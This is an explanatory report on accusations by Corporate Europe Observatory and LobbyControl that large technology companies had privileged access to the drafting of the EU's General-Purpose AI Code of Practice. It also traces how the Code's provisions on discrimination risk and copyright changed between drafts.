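# Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl on industry access to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

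## How the Code was drafted and who could take part, 2024 to early 2025

On 30 April 2025, two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that large technology companies had better access than other participants to the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and had used it to weaken the text. The European Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that everyone involved had an equal chance to contribute "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

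The Code is voluntary. Companies that develop the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, organised the drafting and also enforces the rules that the Code explains.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024), which invited people to join the drafting, describes large generative models that produce text, audio, images or video as the typical case. In later guidelines, the European Commission added a numerical test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text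 into images or video. A company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market is a model provider, wherever the company is based.

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every model provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rightsholders' notices that reserve their works. And it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

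The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. By default, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though its provider may argue that it is an exception. Training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros at the time, and only a handful of companies developed such models. Under Article 55 of the Act, these companies must also evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack.

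These duties, set out in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, are binding but loosely worded. They leave open how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary must be, which risks a provider must test for and who checks the tests, so much of their practical meaning was still unsettled when the drafting began. Article 56 leaves such matters to codes of practice, which the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate". The official rationale, in Recital 116, is that a code can reflect the state of the art and draw on a diverse set of perspectives. The Commission's original proposal for the Act did not specifically address these models, and legislators added the rules during the negotiations, as Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) recounts. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the joint report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that negotiators watered down most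 of the binding obligations in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary text.

### What a provider gains by following the Code

Providers that sign the Code have the same obligations under the Act as those that don't, but they can use the Code to show that they comply. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises for them. The AI Office may also count a company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the first year, up to 2 August 2026, the Commission undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

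The protection is limited because following the Code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption that it has met its obligations. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can provide that presumption. A provider that declines the Code and has no such standard to follow must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission expects the measures it uses to be adequate, effective and proportionate.

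If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law. The original Act also allowed the Commission to use an implementing act to approve a finished code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, removed that power by replacing the paragraph that contained it. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate after taking the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit. Both have confirmed that this Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

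### From the call for participants to the third draft

The AI Office published its call on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and closed it on 25 August. Interested groups had less than four weeks to respond, during the summer holidays. The timetable was tight because Article 56 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before model providers' duties began to apply.

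Participation was unpaid, and every organisation had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbyists. Model providers needed either operations in the EU or evidence of genuine steps towards planned ones. Civil society organisations needed an existing presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the subject and evidence that they represented the people they spoke for. The AI Office advised organisations that represented only themselves to work through a larger body. Academics and other independent experts took part as individuals and needed only relevant expertise, wherever in the world they were based. An American company preparing to enter the European market could therefore join, but an American rights group with no European office could not, although its experts could apply in their own names.

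Alongside the call, the AI Office ran a public consultation. The almost 430 submissions it received were to form the basis of the first draft. The AI Office presented early results at the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, an online meeting with nearly 1,000 attendees, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Only applicants the AI Office had accepted could attend.

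Thirteen independent experts, not the plenary, wrote the Code. They were the chairs and vice-chairs of the plenary's working groups (hereafter "the chairs"), and the AI Office chose them from among the applicants. The group, cited for the third draft as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The selection criteria were expertise, the ability to run a process of this size, and independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect a chair's impartiality. The chairs were unpaid. They had to summarise the submissions, moderate the discussions and write successive drafts based on them, with logistical support from outside contractors.

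Participants could join as many of the four working groups as they liked:

- transparency and copyright, which covered the duties of all model providers
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical measures to mitigate systemic risks
- risk management and governance inside the companies

The chairs' first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and plenary participants had until noon on 28 November to comment in writing, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). This was the longest of the three comment periods, and it ran across Christmas and New Year. The third draft followed on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. It contained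 two commitments for all model providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs missed the 2 May deadline for the final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

### Who could attend which meeting

All approved participants, including companies and campaigners, could attend the plenary and its working groups. Each working group was due to meet three times, once for each draft, and participants could comment at the meetings or in writing. Member states met the chairs separately, through a subgroup of the AI Board. Public bodies from Europe and elsewhere that work on AI risk could observe the plenary.

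Model providers could attend all the meetings above and also had their own workshops with the chairs, closed to other participants. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs were to lead the discussion with questions based, for instance, on the companies' responses to the consultation. The meeting was held under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not attribute it to a speaker. Two weeks before the workshop, the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that the AI Office would provide "high-level" minutes to all plenary participants. The watchdogs later accused the AI Office of breaking this promise.

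The Commission openly justified the provider workshops from the start. It said model providers are the Code's "main addressees", the companies that will have to apply it, and should therefore be able to discuss its content directly with the people writing it. The workshops were in addition to the plenary, and their timing was also convenient for the providers. According to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page from March 2025, the working groups met first in both January and March, the providers met the chairs the following week, and a plenary then summed up the round. The March workshops were the providers' fourth set. With the third draft, the chairs also announced plans for extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on other firms' models, but the last drafting round had already begun.

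### What Article 56 provides for

The text of the Act partly supports the Commission. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office "may invite" all model providers, along with national authorities, to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". "Participate" is a stronger word than "support", and the difference seems deliberate. Recital 116 also states that providers "could be invited to participate", while the AI Office could consult civil society "where appropriate".

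Neither group had a right to a seat, however, because the wording is permissive for both. The AI Office gave civil society more than the minimum when it opened the plenary and working groups to it. Article 56 does not mention separate workshops. The AI Office's phrase "main addressees" is fair, because Articles 53 and 55 bind only model providers, but holding closed meetings was a choice about procedure. Article 56(4) gives some support for broader involvement, since it directs the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that give proper weight to the needs of all interested parties, "including affected persons". But that standard applies to the finished text and leaves open how much contact each party should have with the chairs during drafting.

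### Counting the participants

Accounts of the drafting give anything from 400 to 1,400 participants, mostly because the figures measure different things. The figure of nearly 1,000 was originally the attendance at the opening plenary. The Commission later used "around 1,000 stakeholders" for everyone involved, but not consistently. Its drafting page of March 2025 lists member state representatives and observers in addition to the 1,000, while its announcement of the third draft that month includes them in the total.

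According to the watchdogs' report, over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The Commission, however, describes the nearly 1,000 at the plenary as applicants it had already found eligible. The most likely explanation is that many organisations sent several people and that academics and other experts, who joined as individuals, make up much of the rest.

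The highest participant count came with the final Code. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) still referred to over 1,000 stakeholders, but within a week Verfassungsblog reported more than 1,400. The Commission's questions and answers on the finished Code also give a figure of over 1,400, including the member states on the AI Board. They date the process from July 2024, so the total may also include people who only answered the consultation. It appears to be a running total for the whole year rather than the size of any one meeting. Over that period the chairs also received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

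### The two watchdogs

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl as non-profit campaign groups. Corporate Europe Observatory researches corporate lobbying of the EU institutions and campaigns against what it calls privileged access, meaning contact with rule-makers that some parties have and others lack. LobbyControl is a German group with similar aims. The two had worked together before, including on a petition against secrecy in the negotiations where the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission settle the final wording of EU laws.

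Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had worked on AI before the Code and were not neutral observers of it. *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 investigation of lobbying over the AI Act, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations and twelve were with civil society.

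## The April 2025 report on unequal access, and the Commission's denial

### The watchdogs' evidence

For *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed people involved in the drafting and read confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. Three people spoke about access under their own names: Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation; Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council; and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain. Others spoke anonymously, including a source at an AI governance non-profit.

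On the day of publication, the European Writers’ Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirmed that Pfister Fetz and a colleague, the novelist Nina George, had talked to the investigators. The council called the procedures "flawed and AI-industry favoring". The statement otherwise mostly repeats the watchdogs' findings and adds no independent evidence.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate lobbying, and the people they quote about the meetings come from non-profits, a think tank and an authors' body. They quote no chair, no AI Office official and no company employee who had attended a provider workshop. They could therefore show that these workshops existed and name companies on the invitation list, but they could not report what anyone said there. The Commission has published no record of the discussions, and the chairs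 can't easily supply one because they signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written consent.

### Inside the meetings

The watchdogs counted 15 US companies on what they call the "reported list" of organisations that the AI Office invited to the provider workshops. That was nearly half of the list, so the total must have been just over 30. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and European firms such as Mistral AI of France and SiloAI of Finland. The wording Kroet quotes in Euronews, that the workshops "included" the 15 companies, goes slightly further than the full report, because an invitation does not prove attendance.

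The other 350 or so organisations, which had less access, included academics, small businesses and large European companies as well as campaigners. They met the chairs in large online meetings where, the watchdogs write, participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though unnamed sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Van der Geest said the meetings had no chat function and participants could respond to speakers only with emojis.

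The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the November 2024 working groups more favourably. It says participants could give verbal feedback, ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions in polls. Both descriptions can be true, because participants could apply in advance for a slot to speak. But the watchdogs found that the deadline for applying could fall before participants had received the document they wanted to discuss.

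Pfister Fetz had trouble finding allies. She asked for a full list of the individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Companies in the provider workshops had less need of such a list because they were in a small group with similar interests.

Time was also short. The European Commission had scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out about three weeks late. The watchdogs put the delay at nearly a month and say the AI Office neither explained it to participants nor warned them before the draft arrived. The European Writers' Council called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

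The timetable was the same for everyone, but large companies could cope with it better. Civil society organisations often had one or two people following the whole process. The source at the AI governance non-profit said, as an impression rather than a count, that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process. An unnamed civil society representative told the watchdogs that staying risked rubber-stamping the Code, but that leaving might weaken its minimum requirements further.

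### One workshop for civil society

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. It took place on 24 March 2025, according to BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), a position paper from the European consumer organisation. Written comments closed six days later. The European Commission had scheduled the providers' fourth set of workshops for the same week.

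Van der Geest said the organisers told civil society that only minor changes were still possible, and she concluded that they saw its input as "secondary at best". BEUC, by contrast, thanked the chairs for the workshop and praised their openness and constructive approach throughout, although it found significant shortcomings in the draft. It also accepted that there was limited scope for substantial changes to the final version, so it confined its comments to two main points. Its paper therefore supports van der Geest on how late the workshop came, but not her view that the organisers gave civil society little weight.

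### The promised minutes

The most specific accusation concerns the minutes of the provider workshops. In October 2024, the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) promised high-level minutes to all plenary participants. On 19 December, eight weeks after the workshop, the Commission said that "Minutes were taken and will be shared". By late March 2025, the Commission's drafting page no longer mentioned minutes and said only that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions".

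The watchdogs' unnamed sources said that participants never received the minutes. The AI Office's promise is on the public record, but the claim that the office broke it rests on these sources. The Commission could easily have refuted the claim by giving the date it sent the minutes, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier did not mention them in the comments that Kroet quotes.

There is no public sign that participants later received the minutes, but the Commission appears to hold minutes of some workshops. In December 2025, a researcher used the EU's access-to-documents rules to request documents about the drafting, and the Commission replied with a list of the types of document it held. The researcher then narrowed the request, asking among other things for five sets of workshop minutes and a list of all participants, the kind of list Pfister Fetz had wanted. The Commission later sent several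 replies with attachments. It is unclear from the correspondence whether the five sets came from provider workshops or whether the Commission released them.

If the AI Office had sent the minutes out on time, other participants could have learned which measures the providers objected to and why, and answered those objections in their written comments. The minutes were only to be "high-level", however, and could not have attributed remarks to particular companies.

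### The Commission's denial

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had no reply by the time they published. Regnier responded afterwards through Euronews, telling Kroet that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had had the same channels.

The working groups and the written comments did fit that description. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft through a dedicated platform, according to the European Commission. A campaign group could use this channel to make a detailed case. The watchdogs' complaints about emojis and Slido concern only the live meetings, as does the summary of their findings that Kroet quotes, in which other participants were mostly limited to up-voting.

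Taken literally, though, the claim about the "same channels" is wrong. The European Commission had called the provider workshops "crucial" when it announced them six months earlier, because providers could talk directly with the chairs in all four drafting rounds. Apart from the member states, no other participants had a comparable series of meetings. Regnier may have meant that nobody's views counted for more than anyone else's, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what the chairs heard and how they used it.

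The chairs also held one-to-one meetings. The Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows that Alexander Peukert, the co-chair responsible for the copyright rules, had at least nine online meetings with AI developers between January and May 2025: two with OpenAI and one each with Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba. He met rightsholders at least five times over the same months, including two meetings with the German news agency Deutsche Presseagentur and one with the International Confederation of Music Publishers. He also met the Open Future Foundation, a non-profit.

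This list gives Regnier some support, because Peukert also met the developers' opponents, though developers had more of the meetings. The list covers only one of the 13 chairs, and it may not be typical, because copyright is the area where the companies faced the best-organised opposition. It also describes the subject of most meetings in only a few words, such as "Discussed 2nd draft".

After the report came out, critics alleged that access had become more unequal in the final months. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They cited no document and named no witness. Paul Nemitz had retired that year from the Commission, where he was the director responsible for fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati works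 on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit.

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act made a similar complaint in July. They asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes when most providers had "reportedly received the full text". The word "reportedly" suggests that they, too, were relying on what others had told them. If the allegation is true, it is more serious than the complaint about workshops, because the Commission had announced the workshops openly but never announced that companies would get early access to the final text.

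### Google's complaint about being outnumbered

According to the watchdogs, Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". The watchdogs argued that only a superficial reading could support this claim.

Google's complaint is numerically accurate. Just over 30 of the nearly 400 approved organisations, or about one in twelve, were on the list for the provider workshops. But the watchdogs were measuring how often and how directly each group could talk to the people writing the Code. A small group can be outnumbered in the plenary and still have far more time with the chairs.

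Google's count also leaves out the developers' likely allies, since many of the "other stakeholders" were businesses too. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* reports, without giving a source, that nearly half of participants came from industry and 11% represented civil society. If these figures are right, industry outnumbered civil society by about four to one. Not everyone from industry would have sided with the developers, because companies that build on other firms' models want more information from those firms.

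Being outnumbered also mattered less than it would have in a vote, because the chairs did not have to follow the majority. It mattered most on Slido, where up-votes decided which questions the chairs answered and a group of 30 could easily be outvoted. The developers had the least reason to worry about this, because they could ask their questions again in their own workshops.

Google told the German government something similar. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper from February 2025, it described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". This is misleading, because the chairs were independent experts, many of them from universities.

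The paper also shows that the companies had ways to influence the Code outside the official process. Google Germany sent it and five other papers on the Code to ministries and members of the German parliament between October 2024 and February 2025, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the parliament's public lobbying register. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due. Any organisation could write to a ministry, but few could produce papers on that scale. Governments were worth persuading because they met the chairs separately and would later help judge whether the Code was adequate.

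No technology company or trade association appears to have answered the watchdogs' report directly. Andrews reports that when the final Code came out, two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council, commented on its content and the time companies had to comply. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google thanked the Commission for the opportunity to submit comments and did not mention the workshops. The watchdogs say they asked the Commission, the AI Office and the outside contractors involved in the drafting for comment, but do not mention asking any of the technology companies.

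### Whether providers should have had their own workshops

There are good reasons for chairs to talk to model providers separately. Providers must apply the Code and know best how their models work, so they can warn the chairs if a test is impractical or a deadline can't be met. A meeting of 30 companies also allows follow-up questions that a plenary of 1,000 people does not. Farrell told the watchdogs that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the AI Office had given providers direct access but had also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require.

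Confidentiality is a weaker reason, because companies attended the provider workshops with their competitors and were unlikely to reveal much there either, though they may also be unwilling to discuss trade secrets in front of campaigners. Truly sensitive information would need a one-to-one meeting.

The main argument against the workshops is that the companies with the most technical knowledge also had the most to gain from weaker rules. If a provider told the chairs that a measure was unworkable, nobody from a rights group or a publisher was there to dispute it. The chairs had the expertise to check such claims, but other participants could not answer arguments they had never heard. Minutes would have answered much of this objection, as would separate workshops for civil society from the first draft onwards.

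Providers also had bargaining power that other participants lacked, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign it. An unnamed civil society representative told the watchdogs that the Code would be "a joke" without those companies' signatures, and expected the drafters to concede enough to get them. The AI Office wanted the signatures. *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* (Kroet, 2025) reported, from a document seen by Euronews, that at the end of June the Office was planning a workshop on the final Code and the "benefits of signing" it. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because at the time it could still have made the Code the official standard without any signatures.

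Other participants and observers were divided. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry", although it considered the final text more balanced than the earlier drafts. The London think tank Chatham House reported in its commentary *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) that some in civil society alleged privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. Chatham House asked the AI Office to publish its own account of the drafting, including which meetings should be open and which closed.

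The Commission was more open about its next AI code, on labelling AI-generated content. It published the minutes and a list of participants from the opening meetings in November 2025 with its report on them, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). However, those meetings brought companies, civil society and researchers together, so they were more like the earlier Code's working groups than its provider workshops.

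## How the text changed, from the second draft to the final Code

The watchdogs' second claim is that the companies used their access to get a much weaker Code. Their main evidence is a set of confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft told member states what they disliked about the second draft. The watchdogs compared these papers with the third draft and concluded that the companies had largely got their way. The watchdogs published before the final text came out, so they could not account for what the chairs later restored or removed. Their two most detailed examples concern discrimination and copyright.

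### Discrimination as a systemic risk

In the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, the chairs divided risks into two groups. Providers of the most capable models would always have to treat five "selected" risks as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs' example of the last was a discriminatory pattern that passes from one model into many products built on it. The second group included privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. Providers would only have to consider these when deciding whether their model posed further systemic risks.

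Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be moved to the second group, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that their requests used identical words. The chairs then moved it. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) has only four selected risks and puts "risk to non-discrimination" in a separate list of risks "for potential consideration". Both earlier drafts had classed discrimination as a systemic risk, according to a comparison by Fortune.

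After the move, providers still had to define severity levels for each selected risk, including a level they would consider unacceptable, but doing so for other risks became optional. They had to assess discrimination further only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the European arm of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had itself identified.

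In July, the chairs partly reversed the change. Under the final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, providers first list the risks their model could pose, for which they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. The chairs also expanded the list of capabilities that may cause systemic risk to include those that could lead to "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

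However, only four risks are automatically systemic in the final Code, and discrimination is not one of them. A provider must consider discrimination, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it doesn't have to carry out the later steps of analysis and mitigation. The second draft treated its second group of risks in a similar way, and Google and Microsoft had wanted discrimination placed in that group.

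### The drafters' reasons and the objections to them

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products built on the models.

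The chairs relied on the first part. In a note to the third draft, Oliver and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems and the EU's data protection and platform laws.

CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from civil society organisations and academics, reports a related argument that harms to rights arise more clearly in the products built on a model, so the makers of those products are better placed to prevent them. This is reasonable, because a model provider can't foresee every recruitment tool or benefits system its customers will build, and whether a decision is illegal discrimination often depends on how and where someone uses the tool. Simple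 models can discriminate too, which makes it harder to call discrimination specific to the most advanced ones.

In an explainer published with the third draft, which the open letter quotes, the chairs also said they aimed to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that many companies already had. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that a participant in a discussion under the Chatham House rule spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

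Article 19, which signed the letter, objected that the new conditions left too much to the companies. "But what is foreseeable?" Article 19's Dinah van der Geest asked the watchdogs, predicting that model providers would decide that for themselves.

CDT argued that the other laws leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The AI Act requires only public authorities and some private companies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. If that finding holds more widely, some discrimination does grow with a model's capabilities.

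The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also objected. In March 2025 they wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that providers of the most powerful models must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that making this voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. Seven of the eight signatories of the letter, which Fortune published in full, were current or former members of the European Parliament. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the member states under the Spanish presidency. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven members of the Parliament, while the watchdogs count eight current and former members.

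The negotiators' letter is good evidence of their intent, but it doesn't settle what the definition means. The definition mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models can pose. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the definition also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs' reading was therefore defensible, though the Act did not require it.

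### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

EU law allows developers to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved their use. Many developers also train models on datasets that others compiled, and may not know whether the compilers met these conditions.

Under the second draft, a provider would carry out "copyright due diligence" before acquiring a dataset. It would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances from the supplier about the data's copyright status, lawful access and compliance with the data-mining rules, and would check whether these assurances were plausible. Where it could not get enough assurance, as with many public datasets, it would examine random samples but would not have to check every work.

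Google and Microsoft told member states that this measure, together with another on lawful access, would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". The third draft's copyright section (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) only required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data came from web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that lists what automated programs may collect from a website. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough. The law firm Slaughter and May also concluded, in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, that the chairs had limited the scope of the commitments on third-party datasets.

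The watchdogs are right that the measure became weaker, but they exaggerate how much the wording changed. They contrast due diligence with "reasonable efforts", which was already in the measure's title in the second draft. The main change was that a provider had to check only one technical question about crawlers, rather than compliance with copyright law in general.

The watchdogs' other copyright example is wrong. They write that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. These were two separate measures, and the third draft contains both. The chairs kept the ban but exempted open-source models from it. The "reasonable efforts" replaced a commitment to make "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, which can cause a model to reproduce works from its training data. This change also weakened the text, but by less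 than the watchdogs describe.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), drops the measure on third-party datasets without giving a reason. It notes only that EU copyright law still applies when providers train models on material that others have scraped. Signatories no longer promise to check a dataset before using it, which is even better for the companies than the third draft, though rightsholders can still go to court.

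Several other copyright commitments became firmer between March and July:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets | Due diligence, supplier assurances and sample checks | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment to check |
| Piracy websites | Reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites that courts or authorities have recognised | Exclude sites that courts or authorities have recognised |
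| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to comply | Best efforts to comply with certain protocols | Comply with certain protocols |
| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that repeatedly causes infringement | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
| Ban on infringing uses | All generative models | Open-source models exempt | Open-source providers must alert users to the ban |
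| Summary of copyright policy | Must publish | Encouraged to publish | Encouraged to publish |
| Information on crawlers and opt-outs | Must publish | Reasonable measures to make it available | Must publish, with automatic notice of updates |

Communia (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, had criticised the third draft for making copyright policies less transparent. The chairs restored the duty to publish information about crawlers but left the policy summary optional. A chair did give a reason for the change on infringing output. Communia (2025) reported after the final Code came out that the chair had told the last plenary they were reconsidering the measure because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition.

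### Whether the companies caused the changes

The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, such as a trade association's paper. The timing also fits the watchdogs' account, because the companies objected to the second draft and the chairs changed the third. But this doesn't show why the chairs made the changes. The companies addressed their papers to member states, and the watchdogs have no record of what the companies told the chairs in the provider workshops. The chairs also received 336 written submissions on the second draft, and others may have asked for the same changes.

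The chairs' reasoning on discrimination partly predated the companies' request. The second draft already listed considerations for choosing systemic risks, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether model providers could assess it. In December the chairs thought discrimination belonged among the systemic risks, but by March they did not. They didn't explain in their notes why they had changed their minds.

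The chairs also resisted the companies on some points. One of the watchdogs' sources said the industry had pushed back against external evaluation, yet CDT found that the third draft strengthened the requirement for independent assessment. Samwald and colleagues kept outside evaluation in the final Code, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The companies did not all want the same thing. Hugging Face, commenting on the third draft in *EU AI Act*, criticised the choice of selected risks and said companies should be able to focus on "more immediate concerns".

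If a change that follows a request proves that industry had influence, then lawmakers and civil society organisations had influence too. They asked in March for risks to fundamental rights to return to the Code, and some of those risks did return in July. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune after a meeting with the AI Office that he thought the office had considered the critics' points.

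The case that companies influenced the text is stronger on copyright than on discrimination. The chairs had a legal argument, right or wrong, for moving discrimination. Peukert and Castets-Renard introduced the third draft as a "simplified and clearer" version that kept the core of the earlier ones, but that does not explain why providers should check datasets so much less.

### Signatures as leverage

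Because the Code is voluntary, companies could also pressure the drafters by threatening not to sign. Meta used this threat most openly. According to the watchdogs, its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Nemitz and Oueslati date Meta's refusal to February 2025, five months before the text was final. That month, after criticism from both companies, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

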